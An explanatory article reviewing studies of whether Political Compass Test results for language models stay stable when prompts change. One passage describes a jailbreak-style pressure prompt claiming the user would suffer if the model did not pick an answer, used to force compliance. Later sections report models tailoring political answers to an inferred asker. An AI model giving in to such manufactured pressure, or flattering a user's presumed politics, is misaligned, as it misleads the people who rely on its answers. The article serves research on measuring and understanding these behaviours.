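# "Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?": how stable are survey measurements of language models' values?

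## The Political Compass Test and its use on language models

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on very large collections of human writing, and it answers questions by generating text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Since late 2022, researchers have tried to measure the values and opinions that the models' answers express, and most have done so by giving the models questionnaires written for people. A popular choice for politics has been the Political Compass Test (PCT), an online quiz of 62 items that places the test-taker on a two-dimensional chart.

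*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) uses the PCT as a case study in whether and how the values and opinions in a language model can be meaningfully evaluated. Paul Röttger of Bocconi University and Valentin Hofmann of the Allen Institute for AI were joint first authors in a team of seven. The paper was published at ACL 2024, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, held in Bangkok that August. Its title refers to the worry that a model's results change with how the test is given.

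People want such measurements mainly because language models might influence their users' politics. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, noted that ChatGPT drew more than a million users within days of its release, and worried that a political slant in its replies might subtly sway how they vote. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, compared the danger to that of slanted news media. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, were concerned instead about software built on top of language models, such as hate speech filters. In their experiments, filters built on left-leaning models were better at catching hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, while those built on right-leaning models tended to be better at catching hate speech against men or white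 people.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT says it has no political views when asked directly, yet political questionnaires keep finding a left lean. A questionnaire gets around this denial by asking about many specific issues and adding up the answers. It is also inexpensive and produces a score that researchers can compare across models, or with people who have answered the same items. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) describes a comparison with people. ChatGPT first placed itself on a left-right scale and then answered 16 political economy questions. The researchers used survey data to find where people who gave similar answers placed themselves on the scale. By this measure, ChatGPT's answers were further left than its own estimate.

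Röttger and colleagues accept the reasons for studying language models' values but doubt that the Political Compass Test is a good way to do it. Users do ask chatbots about controversial subjects, but rarely through multiple-choice survey questions.

### The questionnaire

The test's makers argue on the Political Compass website that a single left-right line works for economics but misleads about social attitudes. They cite France's National Front, which commentators call far right although its economic policies have at times been to the left of the French Socialist Party's. They therefore added a second axis, so the test has a horizontal axis from economic left to economic right and a vertical axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Each goes from −10 to 10, with left and libertarian on the negative side.

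The 62 propositions are single sentences on six topics: country and world (7), the economy (14), personal social values (18), wider society (12), religion (5) and sex (6). Examples include "The freer the market, the freer the people" and "All authority should be questioned". Some are further from ordinary politics, like the claim that astrology accurately explains many things. For each proposition, the respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

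Pew Research Center's political quiz, which is designed for humans, makes people choose between two statements with no middle option. Pew has received many complaints that the right answer lies somewhere in between. It replies that forced choices help to show how a person's values on several dimensions relate to one another. This reasoning assumes that the respondent has values and would lean one way if pressed.

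The score is a weighted sum. If aᵢ stands for the answer to proposition i, the two coordinates have the general form

economic score = w₁(a₁) + w₂(a₂) + … + w₆₂(a₆₂)

social score = v₁(a₁) + v₂(a₂) + … + v₆₂(a₆₂)

where wᵢ and vᵢ are the points that each possible answer earns on the two axes. How a quiz sets such points matters a good deal. For Pew Research Center's *Political Party Quiz* (2012), Pew weighted each question by how strongly it correlated with party identification among voters, and put the zero at the score of the average registered voter. Critics of the PCT complain that its scoring is unclear. Without an anchor like Pew's, "left" on the chart need not mean left of the average voter anywhere. Feng and colleagues, who used the test, list further complaints: a libertarian bias, vague statements and a preoccupation with Western debates.

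Adding up the answers also loses information, because strong views that pull in opposite directions cancel. A respondent with such views lands near the middle, along with people who have no strong views. This is a practical problem with language models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked moderate on average while taking conservative positions on security and liberal ones on social justice.

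Röttger and colleagues chose the PCT despite knowing the objections to it. Many papers had used it, its format matches that of most other value tests for language models, and they thought many alternatives had even weaker grounding. Several researchers had used, for example, a "political coordinates test" from a website that also offers a test of which Greek god the user most resembles.

### From prompt to coordinates

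A person takes the PCT by clicking through a web page, but to give the test to a language model, someone has to write a prompt (the text sent to the model) and interpret the response. The questionnaire does not specify how to do either.

1. The tester picks a model, a version of it, and a way in, either the public chat window or a programming interface. With the interface comes a temperature, the setting that governs how much chance enters into the choice of each next word. The tester also decides how many times to run the test.
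2. An opening question comes first in the prompt, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition". "What is your view" would do equally well. The fixed wording into which the tester drops each item is the prompt template.
3. Next comes the proposition. It can go in alone or in a list with others, in the original order or shuffled, in English or in translation.
4. The four answer options usually follow. A tester who leaves them out and lets the model write freely has moved to an open-ended setting.
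5. Many testers then add a forced choice prompt, an instruction meant to make the model pick one of the options. Hartmann and colleagues opened theirs with "You can only answer with" and listed the four labels. Motoki and colleagues told ChatGPT that they wanted no details on how it chose.
6. The model replies, and the tester has to turn the reply into one of the four answers, by eye, with a program that looks for the labels, or with a stance classifier, a second model that labels whether a text agrees or disagrees with a statement.
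7. Finally the tester scores the 62 answers, and decides whether to report one run, an average or the whole scatter.

Step 5, the forced choice, is the contentious one. Some researchers have presented it as a way to reveal a model's inherent biases, others simply as a way to keep the model to the options on the form. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes no side until forced to, the side it then takes is poor evidence about the model.

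Results also depend heavily on step 6. A valid answer on the PCT picks exactly one of the four options. A reply that weighs both sides, or declines to take one, may be perfectly reasonable, but it is invalid because it can't be scored. Testers have handled invalid replies differently. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots, because any single test is open to challenge. Rozado sent each item up to ten times until the chatbot gave a valid answer, and chose an answer at random if it never did. In 2023, Sasuke Fujimoto and Kazuhiro Takemoto put each item to the model 20 times and kept the most common valid answer. They broke ties by keeping the most biased answer, which can only push a result away from the centre.

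### Three studies from 2023

The earliest PCT study that Röttger and colleagues found is a January 2023 paper by Hartmann and colleagues, who typed prompts by hand into ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Besides the PCT, they used two voting advice tools, the German Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer, which match a voter's answers to the positions of the parties. The three instruments contain 130 statements in total, and the paper's headline figure of 630 counts repeats. On the Wahl-O-Mat, which has a neutral option, ChatGPT's answers agreed most with the German Greens, at 72.4%. The PCT, which has no neutral option, placed the model on the libertarian left.

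Hartmann and colleagues then ran five checks. They repeated the test, reversed the order of the statements, added "please respond" and "thank you", negated every statement, and translated the prompts into Spanish. ChatGPT stayed in the same quadrant each time, and they called the finding robust. Röttger and colleagues noticed in the same charts that negating the statements had moved the model substantially closer to the centre. Each variant was run only once, so it is hard to know how much of that shift was chance. The checks support a claim about ChatGPT's quadrant and a weaker claim about its position within that quadrant.

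Motoki and colleagues took chance more seriously. According to the University of East Anglia, where Fabio Motoki works, they tested version 3.5 in spring 2023. They put the 62 propositions to ChatGPT 100 times, in a new random order each time, and coded the answers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). They did this with no role assigned and again with ChatGPT told to answer as an average Democrat or an average Republican. Then they averaged the answers to each item and fitted a line across the 62 items:

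default answerᵢ = β₀ + β₁ × role-played answerᵢ + errorᵢ

The standardised slope β₁ is the correlation between the two sets of answers. It was 0.96 for the Democrat and −0.12 for the Republican, the latter indistinguishable from zero. Motoki and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had a "significant and systematic political bias" towards the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in the United Kingdom.

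This design needs no coordinates, so the doubts about PCT scoring do not apply to it. But it relies on ChatGPT's own idea of a Democrat, and one of the paper's extra tests raises questions about that idea. When ChatGPT played a member of the military, its answers were closer to those it gave as a Democrat than to those it gave as a Republican, although American service members lean Republican. Motoki and colleagues took this as more evidence of bias, but it is at least as good a reason to wonder whether the simulated Republican resembles real ones. As a check, they also plotted the 100 runs on the PCT chart and found that the same role could land in quite different places, sometimes on opposite sides of an axis.

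Feng and colleagues tested 14 models without a forced choice. They asked those that could write replies to respond to each statement ten times in their own words, and used a stance classifier to judge whether each response agreed. People checked a sample of 110 responses, and the classifier was right on 97% of those with a clear stance. For older models such as BERT, which fill in blanks instead of writing replies, the researchers left a gap in "I … with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose". They used a cut-off of 0.3, set by trial, to decide whether an answer counted as "strong".

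The 14 models landed in all four quadrants. BERT and its relatives were generally more authoritarian than the GPT models, and the models differed more on social questions than on economic ones. Feng and colleagues mainly wanted to use the test to measure change in models. When they trained RoBERTa further on left-leaning Reddit posts, its social score went from 2.97 to −3.03, though most shifts from further training were small. They also reworded both the prompts and the propositions for four models, and judged the results "moderately stable". Their paper won a Best Paper Award at ACL 2023, which may have helped the PCT's standing in the field.

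### The literature review

To find out how typical these three were, Röttger and colleagues searched Google Scholar, the preprint server arXiv and the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, for "political compass" together with variants of "language model". As of 12 February 2024, the searches returned 265 results, which included 57 different articles. Only 12 of those ran the PCT on a language model. The other 45 used the phrase in another sense or referred to someone else's results.

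Ten of the 12 articles forced models to choose an answer, though not all disclosed the exact wording they used to do so. The two exceptions were Feng and colleagues and a study of Bangla language models that copied their method. Only the three articles described above tested robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompt, and the reviewers judged that none of them settled the matter. Eight articles did not report generation settings such as temperature, and six of those very likely ran each prompt once with some randomness switched on. All 12 tested a version of GPT-3.5, but only five tested any other model, and only three included a model whose weights are open to other researchers.

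Two of the 12 articles reuse PCT results from a third, an early study by Rozado, so the evidence is thinner than the count suggests. In the forced choice studies that obtained a position for GPT-3.5, its economic score ranges from about −7 to −3 and its social score from about −6 to −4, always in the libertarian left quadrant. Feng and colleagues, who interpreted free-text answers, placed a GPT-3.5 model at about (0, −4). The Bangla study, which used translated propositions and interpreted answers the same way, got roughly (2, 3), on the authoritarian right. These studies differ in model version, language and prompt, so nobody can tell from the published numbers what caused the gap.

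Researchers kept using the test after the review. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) again placed both models on the libertarian left. To separate the model's contribution from the tester's, Röttger and colleagues ran four experiments that kept the 62 propositions fixed and changed the other steps one at a time. They first removed the forced choice prompt, then varied its wording, then reworded the opening question, and finally removed the answer options and had the models write their own answers.

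## What the 2024 experiments found

Röttger and colleagues tested ten models in January 2024. Six were open models, which anyone can download and run: Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), two versions of Mistral AI's Mistral 7b, and Zephyr 7b, a variant of Mistral 7b. The other four were the June and November 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

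The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most likely next word. The same prompt should then get the same reply, so any difference between replies comes from a change in the prompt.

### Without a forced choice

The prompts in the first experiment listed the four options but did not tell the models to pick one. A program counted a reply as valid if it mentioned exactly one option and as invalid if, for example, it opened with an apology.

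No model gave valid answers to all 62 propositions. Zephyr, both versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 gave none, and the newer GPT-3.5 gave one. Among the Llama 2 models, the share of valid answers ranged from 6.5% for the smallest to 45.2% for the middle size. Mistral v0.1 had the highest share, 75.8%, which left 15 propositions without a score, and Mistral v0.2 followed with 71.0%.

Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies, ten from each model. In 95% of them, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion, usually because it was an AI. Most replies still discussed the proposition, with 63% giving arguments for both sides and 22% for one side. Only 6% refused to answer. The two readers disagreed about 18 replies, including ten that only one of them considered a refusal. Counting all ten as refusals would raise the share to at most 16%.

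These percentages weight every model equally, although GPT-4 gave 62 invalid replies and Mistral v0.1 only 15. They describe what a typical model did when it failed to answer.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that a forced choice prompt substantially changes a model's behaviour and does not reveal values it already had. The change in behaviour is hard to dispute for these models, but the claim about values needs more evidence. Developers train chatbots to say that they have no opinions, and a model could open with that disclaimer and still lean one way in everything it writes. The 22% of replies that argued for one side suggest this may happen, but the PCT cannot score them. Finding out whether forced answers are informative about a model's other writing requires comparing the two, as the fourth experiment did.

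### Adding pressure

For the second experiment, the researchers added four forced-choice prompts of increasing strength. In the mildest, they asked the model for only the label of an option. In the next, they also told it that it had to choose one of the four options. In the two strongest, they added that the user would suffer if the model did not comply. This tactic borrows from jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, some of which exploit its training to avoid causing harm.

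The models reacted very differently:

- Both versions of GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers, whatever the pressure.
- The GPT-3.5 versions gave at least 80.6% valid answers, and the older one complied more as the pressure rose.
- Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering once the prompt mentioned harm.
- Zephyr and Mistral v0.2 complied most with the mildest prompt.
- Mistral v0.1 gave a valid answer every time.

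So pressure that helped with one model was counterproductive with another. This makes it hard to compare models, because some won't answer if the wording is the same for all of them, and adapting the wording to each model means they no longer take the same test. Other researchers have placed GPT-4 on the compass using their own prompts, so its failure to answer here is also partly a result of the wording.

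Röttger and colleagues write that models' answers change depending on how the models are forced to choose, but this experiment measured the share of valid answers. They did not report whether a model that complied with both a mild and a strong prompt chose the same options each time. The experiment therefore shows that the wording of a forced-choice prompt determines which models can be scored, but not how much it affects their scores.

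### Rewording the question

Scoring the PCT requires a nearly full set of answers, so the researchers continued with the two models that had complied best, Mistral v0.1 and the newer GPT-3.5. They kept one of the stronger forced-choice prompts, under which Mistral answered every item and GPT-3.5 answered 98.4% of them. They varied only the opening phrase, using ten versions that included "What is your view on the following proposition", "Give your verdict on the following proposition" and "How do you feel about the following proposition".

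A person would probably treat these as the same question. Mistral scored (−3.6, −5.2) when the prompt asked for its perspective, and (−6.0, −3.5) when the prompt asked how it perceived the proposition. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it perceived the proposition, and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to state its opinion. The straight-line distances on the chart are:

Mistral: √((−6.0 + 3.6)² + (−3.5 + 5.2)²) = √(5.76 + 2.89) ≈ 2.9

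GPT-3.5: √((−3.2 + 1.5)² + (−4.4 + 1.9)²) = √(2.89 + 6.25) ≈ 3.0

Both distances are larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the PCT website's chart for the 2020 election. The paper also gives the changes as percentages, with GPT-3.5 becoming 117.1% more left-leaning and Mistral 65.6%. Mistral actually moved further (2.4 points against 1.7), but GPT-3.5 has the larger percentage because it started closer to zero. Points are the better unit here because the centre of the chart is not a natural zero.

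Mistral scored further left when the prompt used the word "perceive", while GPT-3.5 scored less far left, so no simple correction for wording would work on both models. Wording also affects comparisons between them. When both were asked how they perceive the propositions, Mistral scored 4.5 points to the left of GPT-3.5 on economics. When Mistral was asked for its perspective and GPT-3.5 was asked to state its opinion, the gap shrank to 0.4 points.

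The PCT's scoring formula is not public, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitting a model to the resulting scores. They found that 18 propositions count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score and one towards neither. A complete reversal, from one extreme answer to the other, moves the score by an average of 1.11 points on economic items and 0.47 on social items. Mistral's shift is therefore equivalent to about two complete reversals on economic items and between three and four on social items. GPT-3.5's is equivalent to one or two economic reversals and about five social ones. Many smaller changes, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", would have contributed too.

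A few items can therefore change a score considerably, so a three-point shift can come from a small change in the model's answers. That sensitivity is a worrying feature of the test. Debevc and colleagues also calculated how much scores vary if someone answers at random. Their figures imply that two such respondents would score roughly three points apart on average, which is about as far as these models moved when a word or two changed in the opening question.

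The results do not look like pure noise. The examples come from a set of ten wordings, which form 45 possible pairs, and most pairs will have given closer results. Random answers would scatter around the centre of the chart, whereas Mistral and GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings. As in Hartmann and colleagues' checks on ChatGPT, the quadrant was more stable than the exact position.

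The movement came from individual answers that changed with the wording of the prompt. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its thoughts, but disagreed when asked for its view. Mistral switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23, and each model stayed on one side for the rest.

Temperature zero probably made some of these contradictions look stronger than they were. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49%, it will always answer "agree" at temperature zero. If a new wording shifts two points from "agree" to "disagree", it will always answer "disagree". With random sampling, the same shift would barely change the average over many runs. Debevc and colleagues found this pattern in newer models, especially Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, whose scores became more sensitive to the prompt as the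 temperature fell. A contradiction in the 2024 data may therefore mean that the model had no clear leaning on that item, which is still a problem for a test that records the answer as a position.

### Writing freely

In the last experiment, the researchers removed the four options and asked the same two models to write their answers. They used ten prompts, each with its own situation. In six, the model had to imagine speaking, for instance at a debate, on a podcast or to a reporter in the street. In the other four, it had to write something, such as a blog post or a newspaper commentary. In every prompt, the researchers told the model to clearly agree or disagree.

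The researchers used a newer version of GPT-4 as the stance classifier. They gave it the proposition and the reply, and asked for one word on whether the reply agreed. They counted anything other than a clear "agree" or "disagree" as "neither". To check the classifier, two of them labelled 200 replies by hand and differed on only five. The classifier matched the final human labels on 99% of Mistral's replies and all of GPT-3.5's, so labelling errors can't explain much of the results that follow.

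For each proposition, the researchers compared the majority answer across the ten multiple-choice wordings with the majority answer across the ten free-text situations. GPT-3.5 went from agreeing to disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 23. Neither model went from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition. On one proposition, Mistral agreed under every multiple-choice wording and disagreed in every free-text situation.

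This is the paper's most important result because it bears on whether testing models is worthwhile. If PCT answers predicted what a model writes elsewhere, the test would be useful however artificial it looked. For these two models, the answers failed to do so on about a third of the propositions. A single odd wording can't explain the mismatch, because the comparison uses the majority response across ten prompts for both the PCT answers and the other writing.

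It is much harder to say why the answers changed, because the two settings differed in format, situation and forced choice prompt. Only the multiple-choice version of that prompt warned of harm to the user. The experiment had no multiple-choice question set in a podcast and no free-text question without a scene. Some scenes also specify who is asking, and Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that newer models' answers depend heavily on that.

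The free-text setting was also constrained. The researchers still required a clear stance so that they could compare the answers with the multiple-choice ones, but the first experiment had shown that these models often argue both sides when they aren't required to choose. Some prompts were also more realistic than others, since users are more likely to ask a chatbot for a blog post or opinion piece than to ask it to pretend that a reporter has stopped it in the street.

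### A habit of disagreeing?

All 42 changes went the same way, which is suspicious. This would happen if free text made the models more likely to disagree with any statement, or if multiple choice made them more likely to agree.

The hand-labelled sample supports this suspicion, since 79% of the free-text replies disagreed with the proposition and 16% agreed. Part of this imbalance is due to the questionnaire. Törnberg and Schimmel coded the PCT by hand and found 36 propositions where agreeing is the right-wing or authoritarian answer, 20 where it is the left-wing or libertarian one, and 6 without political content. A respondent who always gave the left-libertarian answer would disagree with 36 propositions, or 42 if they also rejected all the non-political ones. That is at most 68% of the test, so the models disagreed more often than consistent left-libertarian views would require.

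There is some indirect evidence of such habits in other models. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five newer models the same questions in several forms. In English, the models tended to answer "no", and four of the five did so even when "no" meant agreeing. However, the questions concerned legal texts, and Braun notes that an earlier study of Llama 2-generation models found no clear pattern.

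A tendency to disagree would also complicate the paper's claim about ideology. Röttger and colleagues report that both models generally gave more right-leaning and more libertarian answers in free text. On economic items, 66.6% of GPT-3.5's changes and 70.0% of Mistral's went from left to right. On social items, 84.6% and 69.2% went from authoritarian to libertarian. These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem because they match small counts, 4 out of 6 and 7 out of 10 for economic items, and 11 out of 13 and 9 out of 13 for social items.

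Because every change was towards disagreement, its political direction depended entirely on which propositions changed. A model on the economic left tends to agree with left-wing statements, so if it starts disagreeing with everything more often, its score moves right even though it has adopted no right-wing principles. On the social axis, agreement is the authoritarian answer to 25 items and the libertarian answer to 10 in Törnberg and Schimmel's coding. Changes spread evenly over those items would be about 71% libertarian, which is close to Mistral's 69.2%. GPT-3.5's figure is higher, but by fewer than two items. The comparison is rough, because only propositions that a model had first agreed with could change in this way, but it is enough to cast doubt on the ideological shift. The mismatch between the two settings remains whether or not the shift was ideological.

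Free text did not make the answers stable either. GPT-3.5 still contradicted itself across situations on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10, down from 23 and 14 in multiple choice. The drop may not mean that free text produces more stable answers, because a general tendency to disagree could also cause it, as Röttger and colleagues point out. A model that disagrees with nearly everything has few chances to contradict itself. Replies that take no side also cannot contradict other replies, and GPT-3.5's share of these rose from 1.9% to 8.7% in free text.

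### Two models and no human baseline

The results on rewording and free text come from two models, chosen because they followed instructions. Mistral v0.1 complied with every forced choice prompt. The experiments can't show whether models this compliant are also unusually sensitive to the rest of the prompt. The last two experiments used GPT-4, the strongest of the ten models, only to classify stances. Results from two models are enough to refute the assumption that one wording reveals a model's position on the compass, but not to estimate how far a typical model's score would move.

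It is also unclear how much people's answers would change with the same rewordings. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that wording affects human answers, which survey researchers have known for decades, but they call the instability of language models "clearly much more extreme". In the first version of the paper, they stated that they had made no direct comparison with human answers to the PCT. Their judgement is plausible, given how small the changes in wording were. It could easily be tested by giving the ten versions of the question to ten groups of people and comparing the groups' scores.

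Röttger and colleagues interpreted their results fairly cautiously, placing the models they tested somewhere between a role-player that can produce many different characters and a person with fixed views. On some propositions a model gave the same answer however it was asked, while on others its answers to new prompts seemed to be drawn from a range of possible opinions. Murray Shanahan and colleagues had argued in 2023 that the role-player is the better description of a language model, but they were writing about models that had only learned to predict text. Chatbots are trained further on human preferences, which gives them default ways of responding, so it makes some sense to ask what values those defaults express. Röttger and colleagues thought it plausible that more thorough training would make future models steadier.

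## What makes the answers change, and whether newer models are steadier

When Röttger and colleagues moved from multiple choice to free text, they changed several things at once, so nobody could tell which change mattered. Later researchers have separately varied the layout of the options, who seems to be asking, and the task. Some tested models released in 2025 and 2026.

### The layout of the options

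*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the prompt affects answers to opinion questions more than answers to factual ones. The researchers gave models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) three sets of factual questions and three sets of opinion items, including the PCT. They altered the prompts in seven ways, for instance by rewording the instruction, adding typos or reordering the options.

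For each question, they calculated a consistency ratio:

consistency ratio = variants that got the most common answer ÷ all valid variants

If a model answers "agree" to eight of ten variants, "disagree" to one and "strongly agree" to one, the ratio is 0.8. These are some of the averages:

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion items |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
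| Changing the layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Replacing the labels A to D | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Rewording the instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Swapping in near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

The ratio of 0.888 for rewording is compatible with a lot of inconsistency. If a model answers each of the PCT's 62 propositions under ten wordings, it gives 620 answers. At that ratio, about 69 of them differ from the model's usual answer to the same proposition. Those 69 could all fall on about ten propositions, or they could be spread so that every proposition gets at least one. The ratio therefore does not conflict with the 2024 finding that one model switched sides on 14 propositions and another on 23.

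The ratio of 0.328 for reordering is close to 0.25, the lowest possible for a question with four options, but it may be low partly because the researchers compared letters instead of answers. If a model always picks "agree" and the researchers move that option from B to D, the letter changes but the answer does not. Kamal and colleagues say they translated substituted labels back to the original options, but they describe no such step for reordered opinion items. The 0.485 for factual questions raises the same doubt, because a model that usually finds the right answer wherever it is placed should score much higher.

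Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, found nearly the opposite pattern in a large model. They had seven open models take the PCT while playing thousands of invented people. Reordering the options moved the average position of Llama 3.1 70B by less than 0.1 points on the compass, while rewording the prompt moved it by about 0.7. Averages over many characters can hide individual switches, but a model that simply picked by position would be unlikely to shift so little. Some of the smaller models moved much more when the order changed. Option order is worth randomising, but 0.328 is probably a poor guide to how much it matters.

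### Who seems to be asking

A prompt can also suggest who wants the answer. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the PCT, a Pew political quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. They knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered the survey questions. They collected 30,990 responses.

When the prompt gave no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. On the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties, 70–77% of the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' answers than to the Republicans'. When Törnberg and Schimmel began the prompt with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", that share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and five of the six models moved to the right of centre on the PCT. When the prompt instead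 presented the asker as a progressive Democrat, the share rose by only 10 to 17 points.

Törnberg and Schimmel think that the models fit their answers to the asker, even when the prompt names nobody. On this view, the models treat a bare survey question as coming from an academic researcher who wants left-wing answers. In a follow-up on 30 questions, the researchers asked the models which answer the asker hoped to hear. The models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time when the prompt named no asker, and 87% of the time when it said the asker was progressive. If the models already treat an unnamed asker as progressive, describing the asker that way should change their answers little.

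Some of the asymmetry arises because a model that starts at 75% can rise by at most 25 points but can fall by 75. The progressive cue produced roughly half of the largest possible shift in its direction, and the conservative cue perhaps 60%, so the two effects are not so different in relative terms. But the limited room to rise may not explain all of the asymmetry, because the conservative shift was about eight times as large as the progressive one on a finer measure, based on the distance between the models' answers and those of real partisans.

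The models may also have read the opening as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but argue that it can't fully explain the result. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used wording that is harder to misread. Their prompts began with a short description of the user, such as "I am a Black man in my 40s", followed by the user's education and politics, and then asked an ordinary survey question. Models still adapted to the user's politics. In the eight models with enough data, stating that the user was liberal rather than conservative moved the answers by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale, while the user's race, gender, age and education mattered far less.

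It is less clear that this explains the left lean in ordinary tests. Törnberg and Schimmel also introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student doing homework. These changes moved the answers less than a tenth as far as the conservative cue did. If the lean came mainly from tailoring answers to a presumed left-wing academic, introducing the asker as a retiree should have removed much of it. The models might also associate retirees with a preference for left-wing answers, but that seems unlikely.

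Users also reveal their politics through their choice of words. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions about the same policy in the vocabulary of opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Across seven open models, switching vocabulary reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs. The paired questions differ in meaning as well as wording, because the loaded terms carry claims of their own. But people who disagree about immigration do ask about it in different words, and a test with a single wording can't show how that affects the answers.

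### What the model is writing

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task context, which is what a model is doing when it expresses a view. They had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between two options, either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each pair of options stayed the same across these contexts.

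In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, ranging from life expectancy to which country has "better vibes". For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether changing the task context significantly changed the model's choices. It did in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons, and the smallest Llama was the least sensitive, with 15. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference much more often (22 of 60 comparisons, or 37%) than paraphrasing the prompt did (3 of 30, or 10%), though these percentages don't measure the size of the differences.

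The second experiment examined a claim by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that large models have coherent value systems, which they had inferred from choices between outcomes such as saving lives and receiving money. Trhlik and colleagues ran a smaller version of that study with 50 outcomes. The broad ranking hardly changed with the task, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but the details changed much more. At the median, the amount of money a model treated as equivalent to a human life varied by a factor of nearly two across contexts. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions, but it did so in none of them in news articles, Reddit posts or prompts with no task.

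These results show that the task alone can change a model's choices even when the answer format stays fixed, which helps answer a question left open by the 2024 free-text experiment. The plain questionnaire also looks less like a neutral baseline, because all five models favoured richer countries more under the plain prompt than they did on average across the contexts. The results don't concern party politics, so the 37% is not an estimate for the PCT.

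Some of this variation may be harmless or even desirable, since a good writer uses different tones for a school essay and a video script. That defence is weaker when the value a model assigns to a life changes with the writing task.

### Are newer models steadier?

Röttger and colleagues thought it plausible that more thorough training would make future models steadier. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) found some evidence for this in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*. They tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on voting-advice questionnaires from seven EU countries, and the larger ones answered more reliably when the prompts varied. But larger models aren't necessarily newer, and the pattern doesn't always hold. In Bernardelle and colleagues' tests, the larger models were generally steadier when the options were reordered but had no consistent advantage when the prompt was reworded.

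Stability also depends on the questions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) has models vote for or against real parliamentary motions, and reports that GPT-3.5's votes remained highly stable when the prompt was rephrased. In 2024, GPT-3.5 had switched sides on 23 PCT propositions. The versions and prompts may differ, but a concrete motion probably leaves less room for interpretation than a slogan about the freedom of markets.

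The clearest evidence that newer models are steadier comes from a gambling task in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a Rethink Priorities study. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller number for certain. They looked for the sure amount at which a model switched from the gamble, and measured how far that amount moved when they changed, for instance, the answer format or the order of the options. The movement generally shrank across five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. They also tested reworded prompts, but only on four current models.

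The scores are deviations, so a lower score means a steadier model. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 scored at or near zero on almost everything. Claude Opus 5 was the least steady of the four current models compared. Its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the choices were presented together or separately. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than the others, which appears to be a mistake, since the numbers show the reverse.

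Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the newer models are steady because they calculate the gamble's average payoff and compare it with the sure amount, which gives the same result however the question is phrased. In more realistic scenarios, the models were also steady when crossing a threshold would trigger a stated disaster, such as a bank's seizure, since that left one obvious rule to follow. They were less steady when the scenario did not settle which considerations should take priority. Most political questions are like this, so steadiness about gambles may not carry over to politics.

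The evidence on politics itself is mixed. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested three closed models in current use, and loaded vocabulary reversed only 4.2% of these models' answers, compared with 16.9% for open models. But the closed models differed widely. In multiple choice, loaded vocabulary reversed 20.9% of GPT-6 Luna's answers, but less than 1% of Claude Haiku 5.5's and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's. The researchers could compare two generations of the same size only for Google's Gemma. Gemma 3 was about as sensitive as Gemma 2 to loaded words in multiple choice, and more sensitive to the user's stated politics, with the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users growing from 1.11 to 1.47 points.

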